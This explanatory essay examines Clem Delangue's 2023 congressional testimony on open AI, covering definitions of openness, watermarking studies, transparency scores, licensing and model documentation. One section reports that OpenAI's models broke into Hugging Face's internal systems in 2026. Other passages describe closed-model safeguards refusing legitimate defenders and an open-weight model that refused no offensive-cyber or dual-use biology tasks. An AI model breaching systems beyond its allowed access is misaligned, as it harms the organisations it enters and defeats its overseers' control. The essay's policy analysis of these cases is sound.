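# Clem Delangue's June 2023 testimony to the House Science Committee on open AI

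## The hearing and what Delangue meant by open AI

On 22 June 2023, Clement (Clem) Delangue, co-founder and chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face, testified before the US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish AI models for others to download. Delangue asked the committee to encourage such sharing and argued that open science and open-source AI are "extremely aligned with American values and interests". Two weeks earlier, two senators had written to Meta to complain that one of its language models had spread across the internet, beyond anyone's control.

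Delangue used "open" for several practices, including publishing research papers and letting anyone download a finished AI model. These practices have different benefits and risks, so how far each of his arguments holds depends on which practice it is about.

### The hearing

The committee called the hearing "Artificial Intelligence: Advancing Innovation Towards the National Interest". Frank Lucas, a Republican from Oklahoma, chaired it. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from California, was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The hearing lasted just over two hours. The official transcript is the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

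Lucas said in his opening statement that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, launched the previous November, had "taken the world by storm". He wanted to know how Congress could support AI development that served the national interest, and he worried about China, whose universities held nine of the top ten places in a ranking by number of AI papers. Lofgren thought regulation might prove necessary, and she pointed out that few institutions outside the large companies had the computing power and data to take part. The stated purpose in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Hearing Charter* (2023), a briefing for the session, was to find ways for the federal government to advance AI "in a trustworthy and beneficial manner for all Americans". One of its six questions was about the opportunities and risks of open-source AI.

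Delangue was one of five witnesses. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a non-profit policy research organisation. Shahin Farshchi was a general partner at Lux Capital, a venture capital firm. Rumman Chowdhury, a fellow at Harvard, had directed work on machine-learning accountability at Twitter. Dewey Murdick headed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Six members had substantive exchanges with Delangue: the Republicans Lucas, Darrell Issa and Brian Babin, and the Democrats Valerie Foushee, Summer Lee and Ted Lieu. A seventh, Haley Stevens of Michigan, only invited him to expand into her state. Delangue's answers to written questions after the hearing are on pages 100 to 106 of the printed record.

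### Hugging Face in 2023

Hugging Face's main product was the Hub, a site for storing and sharing models and datasets. Developers could build its models into their own software and upload their own, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Hugging Face raises $100M in funding at $2B valuation* (2022). The site also hosted Spaces, small applications that run in a web browser. Sharing a public model was free, and the company made its money from paid accounts, computing time and services for businesses. In a profile from the day before the hearing, TIME (2023) reported 100,000 new models on the site in six months.

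Hugging Face's business depended on others releasing their models. A law that pushed developers to offer large models only through their own services would have left the Hub with less to host, so Delangue had a commercial interest in the policy he recommended.

Farshchi also had a financial interest in Hugging Face. His firm, Lux Capital, had led the company's most recent funding round, which raised $100 million in May 2022. According to Lux's *The emoji helping the machine learning community learn faster*, the firm first invested in 2019 and had one of its people on Hugging Face's board. Lucas disclosed Lux's role when he introduced Delangue, and Farshchi named Hugging Face first among the portfolio companies he described. Still, two of the five witnesses stood to gain if Congress favored open models, which is a good reason to check their claims against evidence from outside Hugging Face.

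Delangue, who is French, presented Hugging Face to the committee as an American start-up with staff in ten states. That description was incomplete. Lux Capital had said Hugging Face's largest office was in Paris, and the company told a federal agency the month of the hearing that it was "based in the U.S. and France".

Two months after the hearing, Hugging Face raised $235 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion from investors that included Nvidia, Google and Amazon, according to Latham & Watkins (2023), the law firm that advised Nvidia. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive announced the deal in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), which also put the number of models on the site at more than 3 million. Estrada (2026) calculated that the price was about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue. The sale has not closed.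 In early December Nvidia was still aiming for the first half of 2027, according to *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026). The Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

### The senators' letter about LLaMA

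In February 2023, Meta released its language model LLaMA to researchers whose applications it approved. The full model soon leaked onto the message board 4chan and the file-sharing network BitTorrent, as ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak* reported, after which anyone could get a copy.

On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of a Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In their letter (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), they conceded that outside experts can find and fix flaws in a model they can examine, and that closing the field to newcomers would further entrench the large technology firms.

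They objected that nobody can recall a model once strangers have copied it, while a company that runs a model on its own computers can change it when people abuse it. In their example, ChatGPT would refuse to write a note from someone posing as a person's son and asking for money, but LLaMA would write it. They said Meta had apparently made no "meaningful risk assessment" before the release. Among other things, they asked when Meta thought it necessary to release a full model instead of offering access through a service. They wanted answers by 15 June, a week before Delangue testified.

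VentureBeat's report on the hearing presented Delangue's testimony alongside the senators' letter. Delangue did not mention LLaMA in his spoken or written statement.

### The spoken and written statements

Delangue had five minutes to speak. He told the committee that Hugging Face served 15,000 organisations, including start-ups, non-profits and public bodies. Together they had shared more than 200,000 open models, 5,000 of them in the previous week, along with 50,000 open datasets and 100,000 applications. His examples were mostly modest and specialised, such as software that reads lips for people with hearing disabilities, translation for languages with little online text, and tools that detect gender and racial bias. He argued that American leadership in AI rested on open research and open software, that openness would spread the economic gains to small companies, and that it was a safer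 way to develop the technology.

The written statement, *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (Delangue, 2023), is longer and more guarded, and has three parts. In "Foster Safe Innovation via Access and Collaboration", Delangue argues that outside access helps people understand and audit AI systems. "Mandates and Mechanisms for Transparency and Safeguards" covers documentation, risk evaluation, access controls and licences. In "Invest in Infrastructure and Research", he asks for federal support, including for the National AI Research Resource, a proposed programme to give researchers shared computing power and data.

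In his written testimony, Delangue conceded that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors" and that every system, however open or closed, needs measures against misuse. He left this concession out of his spoken statement, so members who only listened heard a simpler argument.

Both versions are based on what Hugging Face calls "ethical openness", which combines release with precautions. In the written version, the precautions are documentation, technical safeguards such as "gating access to artifacts" (making people ask before they can download a model or dataset), and community moderation. In the official transcript, Delangue's example of a technical safeguard is staged release, in which a developer publishes a model step by step. Gating does not appear there, although VentureBeat quoted him that day as naming both. The transcript is the authority for what he said at the hearing,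 so the source for his commitment to gating is the written testimony.

### What "open" can mean

A language model depends on research, the code that trains and runs it, the data it was trained on, and its weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does. A developer can publish any of these and keep the rest private.

*Open science* means publishing research methods and results so that anyone can build on them. It does not have to include releasing a working system. In 2020, for example, OpenAI published a long paper about GPT-3 but did not release the model's weights.

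*Open source*, a term from software, means releasing code or an AI system's components under terms that let others use, study, change and share them. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition for software, does not accept licences that rule out any field of use, including business.

An *open-weight* model is one whose weights people can download. They can then run it privately and retrain it on new examples. Without the training data, though, they cannot check what went into the model or rebuild it from scratch.

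*Gated access* means that people must request permission or accept conditions before they download a model. The developer of a *closed* model does not release it, and customers can use it only through a service such as ChatGPT.

A model can be gated and open-weight without being open source, because gating limits who can get the files and the licence sets what those people may do with them.

The committee made fewer distinctions. Its charter placed all software on "a spectrum of open to closed" and counted research papers, datasets, code and downloadable models alike as open-source resources. It cited a *Wired* article by Irene Solaiman as its source for the spectrum. In a list of its policy submissions, Hugging Face gives her title later that year as head of global policy. Delangue's written testimony links to the same article.

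### BLOOM, OPT and LLaMA

Three models of the period show how much the choice of word matters.

BLOOM came from BigScience, a research consortium that Hugging Face helped lead. While the model was still being trained on a French supercomputer, Lux Capital reported that the consortium had 900 researchers and the model had 176 billion parameters. BigScience released BLOOM in July 2022, and anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights. The licence, one of the Responsible AI Licenses that Delangue recommended in his written testimony, forbids certain harmful uses. Those restrictions put BLOOM outside the Open Source Initiative's rule, but it was fair for Delangue to call it "an open model" when he spoke.

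Delangue was less careful with OPT, a family of language models that Meta released in May 2022. His written testimony called it "an open-source language model", which is wrong by the usual standard. The licence allowed only non-commercial research. People could download the smaller versions, but researchers had to apply to Meta for the largest, which had 175 billion parameters.

The slip weakens part of Delangue's argument. He brought up OPT because researchers at the University of Maryland had used it to study watermarking, a way of marking machine-written text so that software can detect it later. They needed a model they could run and alter themselves, and OPT's licence allowed that. It did not allow a start-up to sell a product built on OPT. OPT is therefore decent evidence for what Delangue wrote about research access, but not for what he said about small companies building on open models.

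LLaMA began as a gated model, also under a non-commercial research licence. The leak let anyone get the weights but didn't change the licence, so very few people had permission to use them. The senators and VentureBeat still called LLaMA open source. Critics could then use the leak as an argument against open source in general, although Meta had never released LLaMA's weights on open-source terms.

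### Where the testimony changes its meaning

Delangue's examples from the past were papers and software. He named "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper by Google researchers that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and PyTorch and TensorFlow, two code libraries for building neural networks. These are open science and open source in the ordinary sense. When he turned to the future, he used the same two terms but extended them to the trained models that his company hosts. The history is good evidence that a research field advances faster when people share papers and code. It is weaker evidence about sharing the weights of powerful models, because people who download the weights don't need the money, data and skill it takes to build the system from a paper.

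"Ethical openness" also broadens the meaning of "open." If gating is one of its safeguards, a model can count as ethically open even when its developer withholds it from most applicants. Restricting access this way may well be good policy, but it is not open source. Delangue used both terms in the same speech without explaining how they relate.

He also said that open science and open source prevent "black box systems", apparently meaning systems whose makers disclose too little. The committee's charter uses the phrase in a technical sense, to mean that people can observe what goes into an advanced model and what comes out but cannot explain how it got from one to the other. Publishing the weights lets more researchers work on that problem but does not solve it. Published weights also do not reveal the training data, so even the disclosure Delangue had in mind requires more than an open-weight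 release.

### How the definition has changed since 2023

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its *Open Source AI Definition*. A system qualifies if anyone may use it for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, without asking permission. The developer must provide the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Some open-source advocates reject the definition because it doesn't require developers to publish all of the training data. BLOOM doesn't qualify because its license forbids certain uses, and OPT and LLaMA don't qualify because their licenses forbid commercial use.

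The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses a different test of openness. It relaxes some duties for general-purpose models released under a free and open-source licence if the developer also publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer does not have to release the training data to qualify.

American officials have tended to avoid the argument by naming the specific thing they care about. In March 2024 Hugging Face answered a federal request for comment on models with "Widely Available Model Weights", a phrase that doesn't mention licences. The industry's vocabulary has shifted too. Delangue didn't use "open weights" in either of his 2023 statements, but three years later Huang, announcing the purchase of Delangue's company, promised support for "open source and open weight models", treating them as separate categories. Under that distinction, BLOOM and the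 smaller versions of OPT are open-weight models.

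## Whether open release makes AI safer

Delangue's safety argument starts from the idea that outsiders find faults that a company's own staff miss. He added in his written testimony that safety research had relied on open models, and that open developers face scrutiny that closed companies escape. His concession about malicious actors counts against this argument.

Given that concession, open release makes AI safer only if it helps people who look for faults more than it helps people who want to exploit them. Delangue's two main pieces of evidence, a watermarking study and a grading exercise at Stanford, concern only the benefits.

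### Access for outsiders

Chowdhury gave an example of outsiders finding faults. At Twitter, her team opened a photo-cropping model to the public and invited people to look for bias. Participants found that a single dot on a photo could change the crop, and that the model tended to cut out people in camouflage. Her team of PhDs had not thought of either. Delangue similarly told Summer Lee that when developers share models and datasets, other people report biases that the builders would not see.

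But outsiders can test a closed model without having a copy of it. Chowdhury was helping to organise a public red-teaming event, in which thousands of people would try to make models from open and closed companies produce harmful content. She also wanted legal protection for independent testers, because companies sometimes threaten to sue them. Lofgren asked whether testers could register with the government as non-commercial, and Chowdhury said that "would be a great start".

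Some research does need the weights. The UK's AI Security Institute does such work, according to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A developer also can't cut off researchers who already have the weights. So Delangue was right that outsiders need access, but only some need the kind that open release provides.

### The watermarking research

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, set out the University of Maryland watermark that Delangue cited.

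A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model turns the scores into probabilities and picks one. The watermark goes in between the scoring and the picking:

1. The software uses the previous token to set a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
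3. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, then picks the next token as usual.

The bonus is too small to change the choice when only one token makes sense, such as "Obama" after "Barack". When many tokens would work, the model picks green ones more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice, because the lists change with every token.

Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists from the text and count the green tokens, without using the model at all. If the green list holds a fraction γ of the vocabulary, an unmarked text of T tokens should contain about γT green ones. The detector measures how far the actual count, G, exceeds that number, in standard deviations:

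z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

In one example, a 36-token passage contained 28 green tokens, when 9 would be expected by chance. The probability of that in unmarked text is about 6 in 100 trillion. With a threshold of z = 4, the detector should wrongly flag unmarked text about 3 times in 100,000. At one setting, it caught 98.4% of 200-token passages written by a small version of OPT.

OPT mattered because the researchers had to change the scores before the software picked a token, which they could not have done through a service that returns only finished text. They used a larger OPT model to check that the marked text still read naturally, and they built the whole system on Hugging Face's software library. The study supports Delangue well on this point.

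Open models made the watermarking research possible, but the research gives less support to open release as a safety policy, because Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed the watermark for proprietary models. A company that runs its own model can mark everything the model writes, but people who download a model can leave that step out. The security analysis also assumes that public models are much weaker than the watermarked one. Otherwise, as the researchers pointed out, an attacker could just use the public model. The watermark therefore protects less as open models improve, and the assumption now looks doubtful. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December.

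Delangue's written testimony also linked to a follow-up study of how well the watermark survives editing, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Most of the experiments used LLaMA, the model that the two senators had complained about, under its research licence. The researchers asked 14 graduate students to rewrite marked passages and try to remove the watermark, with $100 gift certificates for the three best. The detector could still find the watermark, but it needed about 800 tokens on average, or roughly 600 words, at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and few social media posts are that long. The researchers acknowledged that a sufficiently motivated attacker can break the watermark.

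In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues at Stanford tested a different watermark on OPT, LLaMA and Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They could detect it in 35 tokens of OPT or LLaMA text even after randomly changing 40 to 50% of the tokens. Alpaca's answers were more predictable, which left less room for a watermark, and the detector caught only about a quarter of them. That result is probably the best guide to everyday use, because Alpaca is the closest of the three to an ordinary chatbot.

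### The Stanford scores

Delangue's other evidence was a week-old study, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023). It graded ten companies and research groups against the draft of the EU's AI Act that the European Parliament had just adopted. The draft contained 22 requirements for developers of foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses. The researchers chose the 12 requirements they could judge from public information and gave each developer 0 to 4 points on each, for a maximum of 48. Two of them scored every developer independently, and the whole team then settled the differences.

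BLOOM came first with 36 points, ahead of Google's PaLM 2 with 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 with 25 and Meta's LLaMA with 21 (Tech Brew, 2023). Anthropic's Claude, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 and Aleph Alpha's Luminous each got fewer than 10, according to Techzine's *Research*.

Delangue's figures were nearly right. He wrote that BigScience was the only provider "above 75%", but it scored 36 out of 48, which is exactly 75%, and the researchers had written "at least 75%". He also wrote that "many" providers scored below 25% and gave three as examples, but the researchers named only those three. When he spoke, he called BLOOM the model that Stanford had found most compliant with "the EU AI Act", without mentioning that the Act was still a draft or that the grades covered about half of its requirements.

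Delangue was also citing a high grade for a project his own company had helped lead. The researchers who graded it thanked Irene Solaiman, later Hugging Face's head of global policy, among many others for feedback. But they published their reasons for every grade, so anyone could check them.

Open models did not consistently score higher than closed ones. LLaMA, which the researchers counted as an open release, scored lower than PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Open developers generally did well on disclosing their data and computing power. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, got 19 of the 20 points available for this. Closed developers did better on the deployment requirements, where PaLM 2 got 11 of 12 points. Bommasani and colleagues attributed this partly to the difficulty of monitoring a model after an open release. They also calculated that a developer matching the better of OpenAI and BigScience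 on each requirement would score 42. This is higher than BigScience's top-ranked score because OpenAI, a closed company, did better on some requirements.

A developer earns a good disclosure score by publishing information, and could earn full marks for accurately describing a dangerous model. BLOOM's 36 points therefore don't measure how easily someone could use it to cause harm. Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers, said developers often did not reveal how well their precautions worked, so "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are", according to Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023). None of the ten developers, BigScience included, explained which risks it had been unable to reduce and why. Disclosure still matters for safety, because auditors need information about a model before they can assess how safe it is.

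### Matheny's objection

Brian Babin asked how the United States could keep basic AI research open without creating threats to national security. Matheny replied that researchers were only starting to learn how people might misuse the largest models, and he mentioned cyber weapons, biological weapons and disinformation. He wanted to require red-teaming before anyone released such a model, because afterwards "we're unable to take it back".

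The argument that openness helps people find and fix faults has a serious problem. When someone finds a flaw in an ordinary open-source program, the maintainers publish a fix, and users install it to protect themselves. If a model's flaw is that it helps people build weapons, anyone who wants to build them will keep the old version, so finding the flaw after release may be too late.

Matheny's proposal covered only the largest models, not open AI in general. Elsewhere in his testimony, he asked for the same tests before companies deployed large models of any kind. The proposal would not have affected most of the small, specialised models that Delangue described to the committee.

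Delangue did not answer the objection. After Babin had moved on to overregulation, Delangue returned to the question of "ensuring that open source and open science is safe", but he argued that secrecy slows the United States down more than it slows China. Even if that is true, a model can help the United States compete and still be impossible to recall. Staged release, which he had mentioned in his opening statement, would have been a better reply, because it gives a developer a chance to stop before everyone has the model.

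AISI has since agreed with Matheny on this point, though it accepts that open models have benefits. It describes the risk of misuse after the open-weight release of a model with dangerous abilities as "persistent and irreversible".

### Rules for uses or rules for models

Delangue and Matheny also disagreed about what the government should regulate. Delangue told Lucas that rules should focus on the uses and sectors where the risks are greatest, as they do with software. A transport regulator, for example, can set standards for self-driving cars without regulating every program that might go into one. Matheny thought this would fail for large foundation models because "we may not know enough in advance to specify the use cases". He preferred to test the models themselves.

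Delangue suggested that the government make cloud computing companies with federal contracts require safety tests from anyone who trains a large model on their machines. This would include customers with no federal contract of their own. He compared the idea to the Common Rule for protecting human research subjects, which federally contracted research organisations must also apply to their partners.

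Rules about uses work well when there is a company to hold responsible, such as a bank that uses a model to decide on loans. They do much less to stop someone who downloads a model to commit a crime, since that person is already ignoring the law. Matheny had the stronger case on that kind of misuse, because the developer is the last party a regulator can reach before release. But his method relies on an American contract condition, which would not bind a Chinese developer that trains its models on computers in China. The strongest open models in recent cyber tests come from a Chinese company, Z.ai.

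Lofgren raised the related choice between licensing and registration. Licensing would require a developer to get the government's permission, while registration would require only notice, which would let officials oversee the work and step in to prevent harm. She leaned towards registration, because even the creators of large models did not fully understand them and she feared that Congress or an agency would get a licensing system wrong. Chowdhury worried that strict licensing would stop students from experimenting. She suggested that a licence might become necessary only when a product reached a certain number of people.

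That threshold works for a service like ChatGPT, whose owner can count its users, but it works poorly for open-weight models, because the developer cannot see who is running the copies or withdraw them once there are too many users. Registration would give the government notice of a release, but Matheny's objection would still apply unless officials could also delay it.

### How far behind open models are

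The strength of Matheny's objection depends partly on how capable open models are. If they trailed closed models by several years, defenders would have plenty of time to prepare for capabilities already seen in closed models.

In cybersecurity, open-weight models trail the best closed models by months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, that summer and put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the figures do not show that the gap has widened since.

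Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on a major web browser. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. These findings bear out Matheny's worry about releasing powerful models without testing them first.

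The short gap also weakens the case for closed models. If similar abilities reach everyone within about half a year, keeping a model private delays their spread but doesn't prevent it. AISI describes the gap as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models to prepare. That helps only defenders who can get access to those models and use them for their work without being refused.

### The breach of Hugging Face

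In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into some of Hugging Face's internal systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later. Delangue said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

The investigation gave Delangue better evidence for his 2023 argument than anything in his testimony. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack material and the safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead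 of days. No attack data or stolen credentials had to leave the company.

Delangue responded to the Hugging Face breach by saying that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). He called for every defender to have broad access to AI. In September he cited the breach again at the UN Security Council.

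This single case shows that safeguards on a closed model can lock out a legitimate defender, and that an open-weight model can do the job instead. It also shows that keeping a model's weights private is not enough by itself to protect other people from the model. Matheny's remedy of testing models before release is safe only if the testing environment is secure, and OpenAI tightened the security of its own environment afterwards.

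A single case cannot show how often open models help defenders, or whether they help attackers more than defenders. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it would work with attack material, and SaferAI's results suggest it would do the same for a criminal. Hugging Face was more careful than its chief executive, saying the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

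Restricted access was an alternative to open release. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Such a programme could end the lockout without giving everyone the same ability, although defenders would still depend on OpenAI's approval and might have to send it sensitive data.

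Ted Lieu, who had questioned Delangue in 2023, drew a different lesson from the breach. On 23 July he and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cited the incident as an example. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the bill as requiring large developers to keep the technical means to throttle their AI systems, but developers cannot throttle copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

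## Documentation, access controls and licences as safeguards

Nobody can recall a model once it has been copied, so Delangue's answer to the risks of openness depends largely on what developers and hosts do before and during its release. Documentation describes a model's risks but doesn't stop anyone from using the model. Access controls, moderation and licences can restrict use if someone enforces them.

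### Model cards and other documents

Delangue gave three reasons for documenting AI systems thoroughly. Writing down a serious risk discourages developers from going further in an unsafe direction. Documentation also makes them consider values they might otherwise overlook, and it leaves a record for others to review.

The main document is the model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), and Mitchell later joined Hugging Face. The card for BLOOM, the language model from the BigScience consortium, is one of the fuller ones. Its main fields are:

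- **Model details:** who built BLOOM, when they released it and under what licence.
- **Uses:** what the model is for, mainly research and generating text. BigScience ruled out high-stakes decisions, such as scoring people for jobs or credit, and listed spam, disinformation and harassment as misuse.
- **Training data:** text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.
- **Risks and limitations:** BLOOM may repeat stereotypes, reveal personal information or present errors as fact.
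- **Evaluation:** test results, mostly for predicting text and writing code.
- **Environmental impact:** where the training took place and what powered it.

A bank can learn from BLOOM's model card that it shouldn't use the model to decide on loans, but the card doesn't stop a spammer from using it. The developer writes the card, and Hugging Face doesn't check that it is accurate before the model goes online.

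A datasheet does the same job for a dataset. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed asking a dataset's creators why they collected the data, what it contains, whether the people in it consented, and who will maintain it. The answers can stop a developer from unknowingly training on private or unsuitable data, but only if the creators answer honestly.

Delangue also cited the governance card for BigCode, a project that Hugging Face led with the software company ServiceNow to build a model that writes code. The card explains who funded the project, who made the decisions, and how programmers could have their code removed from the training data. BigCode had to carry out those removals itself. They apply only to later versions of the dataset and do not change models already trained on the code.

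### BLOOM's emissions

Summer Lee asked Delangue how AI could help combat environmental injustice. He talked about AI's own emissions instead, and praised BigScience for publishing the emissions from training BLOOM, though he didn't give the figure.

It was 24.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM* (2022) by Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, Sylvain Viguier and Anne-Laure Ligozat. The calculation has two steps. Training took 1,082,990 processor-hours, and each processor had a rated power of 400 watts, which gives 433,196 kilowatt-hours. The French grid emitted about 57 grams per kilowatt-hour:

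433,196 kWh × 0.057 kg/kWh ≈ 24,700 kg

The researchers then added 11.2 tonnes for manufacturing the equipment and 14.6 tonnes for the electricity the supercomputer used for purposes other than the calculations, bringing the total to 50.5 tonnes.

"Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM" compares the model's emissions with an estimate of 502 tonnes for training GPT-3, for which the equivalent BLOOM figure is 24.7 tonnes. GPT-3 used about three times as much electricity but caused about twenty times the emissions, mainly because BLOOM was trained in France, which gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. If the paper had reported only total emissions, a reader might have credited BLOOM's low figure to an efficient model.

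This is a good example of the value of disclosure, because anyone can repeat the calculation. But the disclosure came late. The model card listed the emissions as forthcoming when BigScience released BLOOM in July 2022, and the paper followed in November. BigScience was also reporting on its own model, and it based the estimate on the processors' rated power rather than an independent meter reading.

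### The library comparison

Darrell Issa, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for copyright, asked whether developers could train on everyone's books without paying and call it fair use. Delangue told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that some people had described Hugging Face as a giant library. He argued that society accepts library lending because it contributes to public progress and should accept open science and open source for the same reason, but he said private commercial use "should be approached differently".

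But a library normally pays for its books. Issa was complaining about developers who had not.

Delangue's distinction also fails when a model is both open and commercial, as with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in August 2022. Its developers trained it on pictures gathered from the web without asking the artists. Anyone could download the weights, and the licence allowed commercial use. Stability AI sold access to the model through its own service, and other companies built paid products on it. A student and a company charging customers could therefore be using the same file. Delangue didn't say whether the artists should be paid in that case, or who should pay them, given that the company earning the money may not be the one that copied the pictures.

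His other point to Issa, that nobody can tell which copyrighted works went into a closed system, was stronger. The non-profit LAION had published the list of image links behind Stable Diffusion, so artists could search it for their work. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to suspected child sexual abuse material in the LAION data, and LAION then took the dataset down. Open weights alone would not have allowed either check, because both required open training data.

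BigCode dealt with copyright earlier in the process, by training its 2023 model, StarCoder, mainly on code whose authors had already chosen licences that permit commercial reuse. It also let those authors opt out. Few developers of general language models could rely on such licences, because most books and news articles don't carry them.

### Gating, moderation and licences

On Hugging Face, a developer can gate a model so that visitors must log in, share their contact details and accept conditions before they download it. The developer either reviews requests manually or lets the site approve them automatically. Hugging Face's servers block downloads by anyone without approval. Manual review can keep a risky model from casual users, but automatic approval does little more than record who downloaded it. Neither method controls what approved users do with the files afterwards, including passing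 them on.

Hugging Face is mainly responsible for moderation, with help from users who report problems. The company can label a page as unsuitable for some audiences or take it down. Gorwa and Veale (2023) described moderating models as particularly difficult for platforms, because a model can contain harmful material and is also a tool with many possible uses. A moderator can look at a photograph and decide whether it breaks the rules, but may see no harm in a general image editor until someone misuses it, for example on a picture of a classmate.

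Delangue's technical examples included the safety filter for Stable Diffusion, which checks a finished picture and blocks it if it appears sexually explicit. People who run the model on their own computers can switch the filter off. The developer of a Space, a browser application on Hugging Face, decides whether to include the filter.

Open Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, attach conditions to a model's use. BLOOM's licence forbids, among other things, harming minors and spreading false information in order to hurt someone. Anyone who passes on a modified version must pass on the restrictions too. Delangue called these licences an enforcement mechanism, but to enforce one, the licensor must discover the breach, identify the user and usually go to court. The threat of a lawsuit matters much less to an anonymous person making abusive pictures at home than to a company with assets and a reputation.

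### Standards and outside audits

Delangue acknowledged that the value of documentation depends on the quality of the tests behind it. He wrote that methods for evaluating bias and environmental costs needed more money and shared places for testing, and that companies should disclose where they deploy their systems so that researchers know which tests are most urgent. He asked Congress to increase funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. He also wanted versions of the framework for particular systems, such as language models, because general guidance is hard to apply.

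NIST did something close to this in July 2024, when it published a profile for generative AI. The profile covers 12 risks, one of which includes sexual images made without consent. It is voluntary, so a developer can ignore it. Ted Lieu had asked at the hearing about making federal contractors use the framework. He thought it was general enough for any company to adopt, but that also means a company could follow it without changing much.

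Chowdhury agreed that large companies spend heavily on making AI trustworthy, and said she had done some of that work herself. But she wanted organisations that exist to protect the public to be able to check the results. She recommended that the United States match Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives outside researchers access to data from large platforms, and a British arrangement under which Google DeepMind and OpenAI had agreed to provide access to their models. She also asked for funding for independent red teams, because new laws required audits and too few people were trained to do them.

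Outside testers would have needed more than access. Lofgren pointed to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, as a barrier to their work. Chowdhury wanted legal protection for testers, as well as agreed procedures for reporting flaws so that companies would treat testers as helpful.

A model card contains what the developer knows and chooses to publish, while an auditor can investigate other questions and publish answers the developer dislikes. Delangue also favoured outside scrutiny, which open models make easier, but the documents he recommended let the developer decide which questions to answer. Chowdhury's proposals address that weakness directly and would also work for closed models.

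### How complete the documentation is

Delangue wrote that Hugging Face led by example with more than 250,000 model cards. That number shows that the format had spread, but not how much developers had written in the cards.

BLOOM's model card was far from typical. Weixin Liang and colleagues, some of them at Hugging Face, examined 32,111 cards from the site in a 2024 study. Fewer than half of the models had a card, although those that did accounted for about 90% of downloads. Developers had filled in the section on training in 74% of the cards, but the section on limitations in only 17%, evaluation in 15% and environmental impact in 2%.

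The missing sections matter most for Delangue's three purposes. A developer who leaves out the limitations may never have thought about them, and a reviewer has no written record to check. Hugging Face's tools may have contributed to the imbalance, because they can generate a model card automatically, including the training settings, but only a person can explain how the model might cause harm.

The largest developers have not done better. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Its team included several of the Stanford researchers whose grades Delangue had cited. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before, though the team had changed some of the indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power and what happened after their models were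 released.

Releasing open weights did not guarantee a good score. Meta got 31, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, all below OpenAI's 35 and Anthropic's 46, although all three had released weights that anyone could download. IBM also releases open-weight models and scored well, so a company can do both.

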